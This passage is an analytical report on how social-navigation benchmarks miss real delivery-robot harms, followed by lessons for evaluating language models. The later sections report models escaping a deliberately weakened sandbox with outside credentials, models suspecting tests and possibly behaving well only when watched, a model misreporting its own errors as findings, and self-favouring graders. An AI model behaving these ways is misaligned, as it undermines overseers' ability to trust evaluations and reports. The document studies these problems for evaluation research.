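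Some of the review's counts disagree slightly, but not enough to change the overall picture. Removing 44 papers from 122 leaves 78, not 85, and the 53 and 17 papers with numbers add up to 70, not 69. More importantly for this report, the review counts metrics and baselines but not crowd models, so we can't tell from it how many of the 85 papers tested their robots among ORCA pedestrians.

### Did practice follow the guidelines?

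The review covers five and a half years, and the guidelines were public for only the last two. Its totals combine all the years, so they can't show whether papers improved after 2023. They do show how much common practice differed from the guidelines, and *SONG*'s reversed definition of space compliance suggests that practice still differed somewhat in 2026.

Researchers have improved their tools more than their research practices. They can now download simulators with several crowd models, realistic sensors, furnished rooms and many metrics. The guidelines' other recommendations mostly take time to follow, and a paper can apparently get published without following them. Manso points out that baselines are not ready to plug in. They have no standard interface, and a method that needs a list of people's positions as input can't easily run beside one that works directly from camera images.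 Francis and colleagues proposed shared software that would compute the metrics the same way for every simulator, but its reference version was still under development when the journal article appeared.

Simulation can't replace asking people, which is also the most expensive part of the advice. Researchers have therefore tried to include human judgment in the tests without recruiting new participants for every policy.

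### A score learned from human ratings

Manso describes a spiral in which researchers keep adding metrics to cover what the usual ones miss. A distance measure doesn't capture whether two people are talking, so researchers add a measure for conversations, then one for crowd density, then one for the urgency of the robot's task. Each addition makes the results harder to interpret, and the list is still incomplete. Manso proposes replacing these metrics with a single score for the entire run, which covers both efficiency and social behavior and comes from a model trained on people's ratings.

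Manso developed a prototype with Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, whose comparison of metrics with human scores opened this report. The dataset contains 4,427 trajectories, 182 from real robots and 4,245 from simulation. Forty-nine people gave 6,481 ratings, of which 4,402 remained after quality checks, presumably those from the 22 raters whose answers passed.

On trajectories held back for testing, the model's score differed from the human rating by 0.162 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. On the control questions, which checked the raters' consistency, it differed from the *average* rating by only 0.066. This makes sense if much of the larger error comes from disagreement between raters, since one score can't match two different ratings of the same trajectory.

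A learned score could make human judgment as easy to use as a collision count, and Kapoor and Bachiller's experiment with a learned penalty suggests that such a score might also help train safer robots. But about 96 percent of the trajectories in the new data are simulated, so raters mostly judged how simulated people and robots moved around each other. The model was therefore trained on few examples of how real people respond. Manso says the prototype needs more trajectories, both real and simulated, and also lists its handling of time efficiency and the geometry of the surroundings among its weaknesses.

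A single score also combines safety with everything else, so a robot that is quick, smooth and polite in nearly every run can have a high average even if it hits somebody in one. Researchers who adopt the learned score would still need to report collisions separately.

### Questions about real scenes

The *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) benchmark tests how well vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, interpret the scene around a robot, a step that comes before movement. The models are shown real scenes and asked where the people are, how they are moving and how they and the robot affect one another. Their answers are compared with those of human participants. The best model tested did reasonably well but agreed with people less often than a simple rule-based program did. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

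The scenes and reference answers come from real people, so a crowd model cannot inflate the results. But nothing in the test moves in response to an answer, so a model may correctly report that a woman is about to cross from the left even if the robot using it would brake too late.

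## 2017 to 2026: delivery robots on public sidewalks

While researchers compared policies in simulated crowds, companies deployed delivery robots among pedestrians who had never agreed to take part in a test. Virginia passed the first US state law allowing delivery robots on sidewalks in 2017, the same year the MIT group tried SA-CADRL in a campus building. The robots carry meals and groceries from restaurants and shops to nearby customers.

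Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, who had worked together on Skype, founded Starship Technologies in 2014. The company had made 1.5 million deliveries by 2021 and more than 6 million by 2024, according to The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024). A later promotional profile, Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, reports more than 9 million deliveries, 2,700 robots at over 270 locations in seven countries, and a plan for 12,000 robots by 2027.

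Other companies have expanded too. Uber Eats and the robot maker Avride came to Jersey City in February 2025, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, and NJBIZ's *More self-driving food delivery robots roll into Jersey City* reports that a competitor, Coco, followed. Avride started in Philadelphia in March 2026. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) mentions Vancouver among the new cities. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a pilot program in four US cities in 2021, told Next City that the robots have since become smaller and slower.

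### Software and remote operators

A typical delivery robot is a locked box on four or six wheels that moves at about walking pace. It has to estimate where it is, plan its route and its next movements, find curb ramps, read traffic lights and decide when to cross a road. The robot in CrowdNav only has to choose its next movement.

Commercial robots also have remote operators, who can take over using a robot's cameras when its software gets stuck or someone monitoring it sees a problem. How much the operators do varies between companies and over time. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's robots around Berkeley by sending them instructions every five to ten seconds. Coco's robots drive themselves while "human safety pilots" monitor them, according to OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026).

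A fleet's collision rate therefore depends on the software, the operators and the passers-by. If a company gave each operator twice as many robots, the rate could rise without any change to the software.

Suppose one operator looks after ten robots, and each robot needs help 5 percent of the time. If their problems are independent, two or more need help at once about 9 percent of the time, so at least one has to wait. Waiting is usually harmless at the edge of a plaza, but not in the middle of a road.

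Several robots can have problems at once for the same reason. On August 31, 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk in Chicago. The company said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) that an error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. An operator who can handle one robot that needs help may not be able to handle eight. A test with a single robot, like the CrowdNav crossing, can't produce this kind of failure.

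Remote operation also raises the question of who is responsible. Estonian law treats a car's remote operator as its driver, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*, a report on a taxi whose operator was sitting about 15 km away. That rule is easier to apply to one person steering one vehicle than to a robot that drives itself nearly all the time and whose operator may be looking at another screen.

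### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a Starship robot working for the delivery platform Bolt drove onto a crosswalk in Tallinn against a red light as a city bus approached. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that the driver braked sharply and that standing passengers fell. The bus also hit the robot. The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport, said that up to nine people were hurt, but *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the number as "at least nine".

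Tallinn Transport and Starship disagree about whether the robot then left the scene. The transport company said that it did, and that leaving without meeting the legal obligations of someone involved in an accident may be an offense. A report by Estonia's public broadcaster, Loštšin (2026), *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, also states that the robot left before the police arrived. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, Starship said its data showed that the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

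Both accounts could be true, because the robot could have waited at the roadside for several minutes and then driven off before the police arrived. A board member of Tallinn Transport said it was up to the police to establish what had happened.

Starship said that darkness, a nearby illuminated advertisement, and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals contributed to its robot running the light. The company kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated, and it announced software changes, according to *Starship Technologies*, the AI Incident Database's page of reported incidents involving the company. The explanation comes from Starship itself, but it is specific enough for someone to check.

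If Starship is right, the robot failed by misreading a signal, before social navigation was involved. A robot that classifies the light as green would not normally call an operator.

This trip would have scored well on the usual safety metrics. The robot touched no pedestrians and nobody on the bus, so its collision rate with people was zero. Wilkins writes that it reportedly continued on its delivery route, and if it arrived, its success rate was 100 percent. All the reported injuries were to people the robot never touched, which is the kind of harm Francis and colleagues warned about in their guidelines.

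A simulated open crossing has no traffic light, road or bus, so it couldn't have shown any of this. Adding a light to the simulation would not necessarily help. If the program gives the robot the light's color as data, every robot will stop at red. To reproduce the mistake Starship describes, the simulation would have to generate camera images of a dark junction with a bright advertisement next to the signal, and someone would have to think of including the advertisement.

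### Two injury claims in the United States

In September 2023, a Starship robot allegedly knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police report, she waited for the robot to pass and then walked behind it, and it reversed into her. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly moved towards her again while she was still on the ground. In Wilkins's stronger account of the allegation, the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

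The police report also mentions a Starship employee who wanted to contact the woman to offer insurance information and "promo codes", as 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reported a year later. Her lawsuit against the company is before the Maricopa County Superior Court, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), and her account remains an allegation.

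A simulated crossing would come closer to registering this incident than any other described here, because CrowdNav would count a robot backing into somebody as a collision. But the simulated robot always receives the position of anyone behind it, whereas a real one may have poor rear sensors or none. CrowdNav also ends the episode at the first contact, so it would leave out the most disturbing part of the allegation, which is what the robot did after the woman had fallen.

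The second claim comes from Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City. In October 2025, he collided with an Uber Eats robot in an on-street bike lane and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. A witness told News 12 that the robot had pulled into the street directly in front of him. She then stood in its way and photographed it before it continued its delivery.

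Shannon's lawyer, Adam Lederman, said he would sue Uber and Avride. He had not filed the suit by mid-May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and two months later *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described it as planned. The witness supports Shannon's account of the crash, but no court has examined that account.

Cyclists are a harder test than pedestrians because they move faster. A cyclist who is travelling at 6 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers 6 m before braking and another 4.5 m before stopping, or 10.5 m in all. The CrowdNav circle is only 8 m across. A robot trained there has never had to respond to anyone farther away than that, or to anyone who needs more than a step or two to stop.

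### Blocking the way

A robot can also do harm by standing still. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a Starship robot had stopped on the curb ramp she needed to get off a busy road. The light was about to change, and she could not go around the robot as someone on foot could have. The university paused its trial of the robots. In 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood posted a video of a Serve Robotics robot getting in his way. Both public accounts come mainly from the person who was blocked, so the details are somewhat uncertain, but such incidents can happen.

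In an invented example, a robot 0.6 m wide stops in the middle of a sidewalk 1.8 m wide, leaving 0.6 m on either side. A simulated pedestrian with a radius of 0.3 m fits through exactly, so a test that uses only such pedestrians could miss that the robot blocks a wheelchair 0.7 m wide. If there is no ramp nearby, the wheelchair user can't go around on the road either.

CrowdNav doesn't even have narrow gaps, because its floor is open and a pedestrian can always take another path. The robot would record no collisions while standing there, and if nobody came within 20 cm of it, its discomfort measure would also be zero. The delay might show up in pedestrians' times to reach their goals, but Changan Chen and colleagues didn't report those, and an average over a crowd would hide one person who was completely stuck.

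### Broken glass and railroad tracks

Most of the other reported incidents involve objects, though people could easily have been nearby:

| Incident | Reported outcome | What a simulated crossing would need |
|---|---|---|
| Frisco, Texas, 2020: a Starship robot ran into a car waiting at a light | Scuffed bumper | Vehicles |
| University of California, Los Angeles, 2022: a Starship robot fell off some stairs and got stuck in a planter | No injuries mentioned | Changes in height |
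| Oregon, 2022: a Starship robot stopped on a railroad crossing | Freight train hit the robot | Tracks, trains, uneven ground |
| Miami, January 2026: a Coco robot broke down on the tracks | Passenger train destroyed the robot | Tracks, trains, hardware failures |
| Chicago, March 2026: a Serve robot and a Coco robot each hit a bus shelter | Shattered glass, no injuries | Glass walls |

The first three incidents come from the AI Incident Database, and the Chicago crashes come from OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026). Glass had already caused problems for RHINO's sensors in 1997. The Chicago robots may likewise have failed to detect the shelters, but a steering fault or an operator's mistake could equally have caused the crashes. A simulated robot that receives exact positions can't fail in any of these ways.

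The robot in the Miami case had a hardware failure, so even a perfect navigation policy could not have moved it off the tracks. The human safety pilots monitoring it could not move it either.

### Did any of these robots win a benchmark?

The incident reports deal with crashes, injuries and lawsuits, and provide no evidence that academic benchmarks like CrowdNav led Starship, Coco, Serve or Avride to choose unsafe software. They don't show that any of these companies chose a policy because of its benchmark score, or that any of the robots used a policy that had scored well.

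Lederman, by contrast, told Newsweek that the companies are "beta testing in the real world", and he expects to find that they need data from the public to make their robots safer. He is a lawyer guessing, on behalf of a client, what evidence he will obtain. But if he is right, the companies themselves consider other kinds of testing insufficient.

The tests leave out signals, curbs, bicycles, wheelchairs, glass, trains and people inside vehicles, all of which were involved in the incidents. A perfect score at the open crossing does not show how well a robot would handle any of them.

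Changan Chen and colleagues built the crossing to study how a robot can move through a group of people, so it is reasonable that the benchmark does not cover railroad tracks. Its score measures that one skill, and a 0 percent collision rate does not show that the robot is safe.

The incidents may also be a biased sample of what can go wrong. Journalists write about a robot that gets hit by a train, but not one that makes a hundred people step off the sidewalk in an afternoon. The ordinary encounters that CrowdNav imitates may well cause more annoyance, and possibly more minor injuries, than all the spectacular cases. Finding out would require data on how often each kind of incident happens.

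### Why the stories don't add up to a rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by some measure of exposure, such as trips, kilometers or encounters with people. For delivery robots, the data on both injuries and exposure are poor.

The companies report the trip figures themselves. Starship's figure of 9 million deliveries is plausible, but it appears in promotional material and doesn't measure how far the robots drove or how many people they met. A delivery across a quiet campus in July counts the same as one along a shopping street in December.

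The count of injuries is worse, because it depends on what reaches the press. The AI Incident Database lists five incidents for Starship, two of which involve reported injuries to people, the ones in Arizona and Tallinn. If one divides naively, that is one such incident per 4.5 million deliveries, which sounds extraordinarily safe. There are several reasons not to believe this figure:

- The list is incomplete. In April 2020, a delivery robot in Tallinn ran into the wheel of a turning bus, as Daily Baltic recalls, citing media reports. Nobody was hurt, and the incident is not among the five.
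- Some incidents take a long time to surface. The Arizona case became public in September 2024, a year after it happened, when 404 Media made the police report available. If the police hadn't written one, it might never have become known.
- The two numbers cover different periods. The Tallinn crash happened after Starship had announced the 9 million deliveries, and the company had presumably made many more by then.
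- The unit matters. The same two events amount to two injury incidents or up to ten injured people, a fivefold difference.

If only one injury incident in ten becomes public, the rate is one per 450,000 deliveries. If only one in a hundred does, it is one per 45,000. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these rates is closest. Even if reporting were perfect, two incidents would be compatible, by the usual statistical calculation, with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in the same number of deliveries.

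The errors could also make robots seem more dangerous than they were. Allegations may turn out to be false or exaggerated, and a person who walks into a parked robot while looking at a phone might appear in the news as the robot's victim.

Fleet growth makes the stories even harder to interpret. If Starship expands from 2,700 to 12,000 robots and each drives as much as before, incidents will rise more than fourfold without any robot becoming more dangerous. A reader who sees four times as many headlines could easily conclude that the technology is getting worse, even if the rate of incidents per delivery has fallen slightly.

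No U.S. federal agency tracks complaints about these robots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People are supposed to report problems to state and local agencies, which in Pennsylvania means the transportation department. One Philadelphia resident, Gordon-Washington, called Uber instead, but the representative didn't seem to know that the company had robots in the city. Someone at Avride then offered to file a report with its insurance carrier, although she had insisted that she was not making a claim. A complaint filed that way is unlikely to appear in public statistics.

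The simulated results can't fill the gap, because the upper limit they place on the collision rate is too high to be useful for a fleet of Starship's size. SARL's 500 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate as high as about 0.6 percent. If each Starship delivery involved just one comparable encounter, that rate would mean 54,000 collisions in 9 million deliveries.

Even a reliable injury rate for robots would need to be compared with the rate for couriers on bicycles and in cars, who also hurt people. A robot that replaces a car trip could occasionally injure somebody and still make the street safer overall. A fair comparison would cover the same trips in the same places and count injuries to third parties, such as bus passengers, for both robots and couriers.

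### Watching the sidewalk

Some researchers have observed what happens around delivery robots in ordinary use. Their studies record the small encounters that never become news, though they don't produce an injury rate either.

Pittsburgh was one of the four cities in the 2021 pilot, and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University observed the robots there and interviewed passers-by. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Sharing the Sidewalk*. They saw robots distract and obstruct adults, children and dogs. They also saw people help stuck robots, and heard about possible problems for people with disabilities. People who knew little about the robots made up their own explanations of what they were for.

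If a stranger lifts a robot over a curb and it then completes its delivery, the company may record the trip as a success. The success rate would then depend partly on how willing people are to help, and it might fall once the robots stop being a novelty.

In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti studied video recordings of delivery robots. People most often reacted subtly and briefly, or practically ignored the robot. The researchers argue that a robot gets through because people on the street make way for it. They step aside, slow down or shift their belongings, usually without fuss.

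This supports Trautman's view that people make room. But it also means that a robot's smooth trip depends on the effort of the people it passes. Stepping aside takes no effort for a simulated pedestrian, but it does for a person pushing a stroller, and someone in a wheelchair may be unable to do it.

Robots also have to make room for one another. Bridgford told Next City about two delivery robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out. Anyone behind them would have had to wait.

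Observational studies are also limited by where the researchers choose to stand, and a robot in a pilot program may behave very differently from one five years later. A few weeks of observation reveal little about injuries that might happen once in 100,000 deliveries. The studies are more useful for identifying events that a test should include than for estimating how often those events happen.

### Rules that use other measures

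Lawmakers and standards bodies mostly regulate what they can check without a crowd, such as speed, weight and force. In December 2017, San Francisco restricted delivery robots to no more than nine citywide, limited them to 3 mph and required a human operator within 30 feet. That speed limit, 1.34 m/s, happens to equal the average walking speed in Helbing and Molnár's social force model.

State laws have been more permissive. Virginia's original law allowed robots weighing up to 50 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. At those limits, an empty robot in Pennsylvania could have about 16 times the kinetic energy of one in Virginia. Most sidewalk robots stay far below Pennsylvania's limits, but Grzeskowiak and colleagues found that collision rates do not capture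 such differences in energy.

Robot safety standards deal more directly with how hard a robot can hit someone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The limit for the lower leg, where a low delivery robot would probably hit an adult, is 130 newtons if the leg is trapped and 260 newtons for a brief impact.

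If a 35 kg robot hits someone's shin at 1.5 m/s and a soft bumper stops it over 5 cm, the average force is nearly 800 newtons (about 39 joules of kinetic energy divided by 0.05 m), three times the limit. At half the speed, the force drops to a quarter, about 200 newtons, which is within the limit. In reality, the leg would give way a little, reducing the force, and the peak would be higher than the average. An engineer can measure the force in an afternoon with a bumper and a force sensor.

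The specification is for adults at work who know a robot is beside them. Its limits were not written for other people on a sidewalk, such as a toddler whose face is level with the robot's lid or a 73-year-old who is in more danger from falling than from the impact itself.

US accessibility guidelines from 2023 call for a continuous clear width of at least 48 inches (1.22 m) on pedestrian routes. They cover how cities build sidewalks, not how robots behave, but a city could require a stopped robot to leave the same width clear. The robot in the earlier example would fail that requirement if it stopped in the middle of the sidewalk, where it would leave 0.6 m on either side. At the very edge it would leave 1.2 m, which is still 2 cm too little, so it shouldn't stop anywhere on that sidewalk.

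Unlike a simulated collision rate, limits of this kind don't depend on a model of how people walk, and an inspector can check them on the actual machine. But they are a poor test of a robot's judgment. A light, slow robot with a soft bumper can still drive out in front of a bicycle or a bus, and the rule against crossing on red did not help in Tallinn because the robot had misread the light.

Judging a robot in service requires data from the street, most of which only the companies have. In Chicago, thousands of people signed a petition calling for a pause in robot deliveries and for more safety data, according to an ABC7 Chicago report linked by Next City.

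## What the case offers to the evaluation of AI systems

Like the makers of delivery robots, companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, want to know how a system will behave among people before they release it. Trials with people are slow, so these companies rely heavily on benchmarks. Four weaknesses of the simulated crossing have rough counterparts in language model testing.

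### When the test shares the system's assumptions

At the CrowdNav crossing, the ORCA robot did far better among pedestrians who followed its own rule than among pedestrians who ignored it. Something similar can happen when one language model writes or grades another's test.

Language-model benchmarks fairly often use language models to write test items or grade answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model generated at least some of the test items in 31.2 percent of them and graded at least some of the answers in 17.1 percent. Only 3.1 percent relied on a language model alone for grading.

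A grader related to the model it grades may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model makes a factual mistake in 10 of every 100 answers. A grader with independent knowledge might catch eight of them, giving a measured error rate of 8 percent. A grader trained on much the same text as the model might share six of the mistakes and catch only four, giving a measured rate of 4 percent for the same model.

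Graders can also favor their own style. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This doesn't show how strongly a grader would favor a different model from the same company, but it is a good reason to check.

Simulated users raise the same concern. If a language model plays the customer in a test of a customer-service assistant, it will probably write in full sentences, read the whole reply and answer the question it was asked. Real customers may ask about two orders at once and forget to give either order number. The assistant could do well in the test because the simulated customer makes its task easier, just as the ORCA pedestrians made the stopping robot's task easier by steering around it.

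The two cases differ in two ways. ORCA robots and ORCA pedestrians run the same formula, whereas two language models overlap only partly, and nobody knows exactly where. But the overlap between language models is much easier to check. An evaluator can have people grade a sample of the answers and see how often their grades differ from the model's, while checking a simulated pedestrian requires putting a robot among real pedestrians.

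Bean and colleagues ran such a check on their own work. They used a small OpenAI model to screen 2,189 papers for the review and compared its choices with human labels on 50 of them. The model's F1 score, a measure lowered by both wrongly included and wrongly excluded papers, was 84 percent. Fifty is a small sample, and deciding whether a paper is about benchmarks is easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

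### What the blind robot would look like

The robot without sensors showed how a system with no skill would fare. For a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the equivalent is a program that refuses everything. Suppose the test has 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and gives a point for each harmful request refused and each harmless one answered. The program scores 75 percent without reading the requests, which makes a model's score of 80 percent look much less impressive. If the test contains only harmful requests, the program gets a perfect score.

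A figure for refusals needs a figure for usefulness beside it, just as a collision rate needs a success rate. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a model with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the filters blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version's, and that Anthropic says they are just as robust. A drop in blocked requests could come from better judgment or from laxer filters. The robustness claim rules out laxer filters, so it is the claim that most needs evidence.

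A less obvious baseline is a base model, which has not had the usual training to be a well-behaved chat assistant. Researchers commonly measure alignment, meaning how well a system follows the goals of its operators, with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by language models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, presumably because they were more capable. Whatever the reason, a good score on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a model's alignment training worked.

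A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which models can find difficult, and they recommend testing that skill separately. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Repeating a few runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

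Trivial baselines are much less useful for difficult, open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A program that refused every project would score zero, so the professional is the informative baseline. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, meaning that evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's in about two projects out of five. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4 percent included a human baseline.

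### Models that suspect a test

Some robots had good safety records around their developers because the developers had learned to keep out of the way. When a language model is tested, the model itself may change its behavior in response to the test.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved organizations. Anthropic tested whether it would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that it used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved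 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, therefore describes the improvement as one seen in controlled tests.

A little arithmetic shows why suspicion matters. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of the scenarios,

measured rate = *s* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *s*) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 80 percent of scenarios and misbehaves in only 1 percent of those. To have an overall rate of 3.1 percent, it must misbehave in 11.5 percent of the others. A second model, whose behavior doesn't depend on suspicion, misbehaves in 3.1 percent of scenarios whether or not it suspects a test. Both models get the same test result, but if they hardly ever suspect a test in real use, the first will misbehave almost four times as often there as the second.

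The error could also go the other way. A model that thinks a scenario is staged may be less careful because nobody would come to harm, and the test would then overstate the danger. Suspicion is therefore a reason to be less certain about the result, but it doesn't prove that the model is hiding something. Evaluators can compare the scenarios in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, but this comparison has limits because the model may not write down everything it takes into account, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as by being more extreme.

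A capable language model could in principle behave well only when it expects to be watched, which is a large difference from the robotics case. There, the robots stayed the same while the people around them adapted without noticing. Simulated pedestrians follow a short formula and can't try to deceive anyone. Bringing in unfamiliar visitors, the obvious remedy for the robots, would therefore not be enough for a language model. Evaluators need data from ordinary use, or tests that a model can't easily tell apart from it.

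Developers can adapt to a test as well. Hong and colleagues note that AI systems are sometimes trained specifically to do well on a benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model's training data already contained the questions. SARL was also trained on the same crossing where it was later tested, but the simulator gave it new random starting positions, whereas a leaked question appears in the test unchanged, and the training data may have included its answer.

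AI developers have an advantage over the academic groups that used CrowdNav because they can watch their systems in use and can catch a model that behaves well only in tests. The figure for blocked requests came from early testing across Anthropic's products. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety report that Anthropic published with the models, also lists a part on behavior during pilot use. Outsiders, however, depend on what the company chooses to publish, as they do with delivery robots.

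### When a score takes the name of a property

In the simulated crossing, "no collisions in 500 runs" was easily taken to mean "safe". In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a similar habit in AI research of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. They object that these benchmarks lack the construct validity for that role.

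Bean and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. They found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example from alignment. Only 53.4 percent presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

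Only 19 of 69 navigation papers justified their choice of metrics, which makes robotics look worse than AI. But the navigation papers mostly applied existing metrics, while the AI papers were introducing new benchmarks and had more reason to defend them.

Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of several dozen models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
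2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

Without ties, the rank correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

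MT-Bench had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability. The figure was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these two alignment benchmarks tracked capability about as well as the capability tests tracked each other. MT-Bench's higher figure could be due to its AI graders, the different questions the two benchmarks use, or chance, since so few models were compared.

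Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

More capable models may really be safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such models are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. Similarly, a robot with better sensors will probably hit fewer people, which makes it safer. A safety score can therefore be meaningful even if it correlates highly with capability, but the correlation suggests that the score would have risen anyway as models improved. This matters much more to somebody judging a new safety technique than to somebody choosing a model. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. An irrelevant measure, such as the number of letters in a model's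 name, would probably have a low correlation with capability too.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of one ability should agree (convergent validity) and that the pattern of agreement should also separate one ability from another (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes, their benchmark scores are highly correlated even across nominally different domains.

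A score can also be named after a property but cover only part of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for coverage of the whole property, and cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 percent concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned reliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

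Public tests of AI systems leave these out, much as the crowd benchmarks leave out traffic lights and railroad tracks. Some other tests do cover them. Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, for instance, come close to testing for evasion of oversight. But someone who reads only public leaderboards would learn nothing about them.

AI evaluators have a harder job than evaluators of robot navigation in one respect, because people disagree about what counts as harmless, whereas a simulated collision has a clear definition.

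Evaluators may also disagree about how much risk is too much. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold. He considers most of the resulting decisions good, but asks what score would have triggered the company's next threshold for biological risk. Francis and colleagues likewise named no maximum collision rate for robots.

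### Two tied models, 17 points apart

Very few robotics studies report simulated and real scores for the same policy. Epoch AI has published something close to that for language models. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and in its work tests, models attempt tasks that Epoch's own employees do, such as designing graphics or planning research. A model's score on a work test is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that it meets, and at 100 percent Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

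In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

A month earlier, the index had seemed to match performance on the work tasks better. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at 166 and 164, and both averaged 65 percent on the work tasks. So models with similar index scores only sometimes perform similarly at work.

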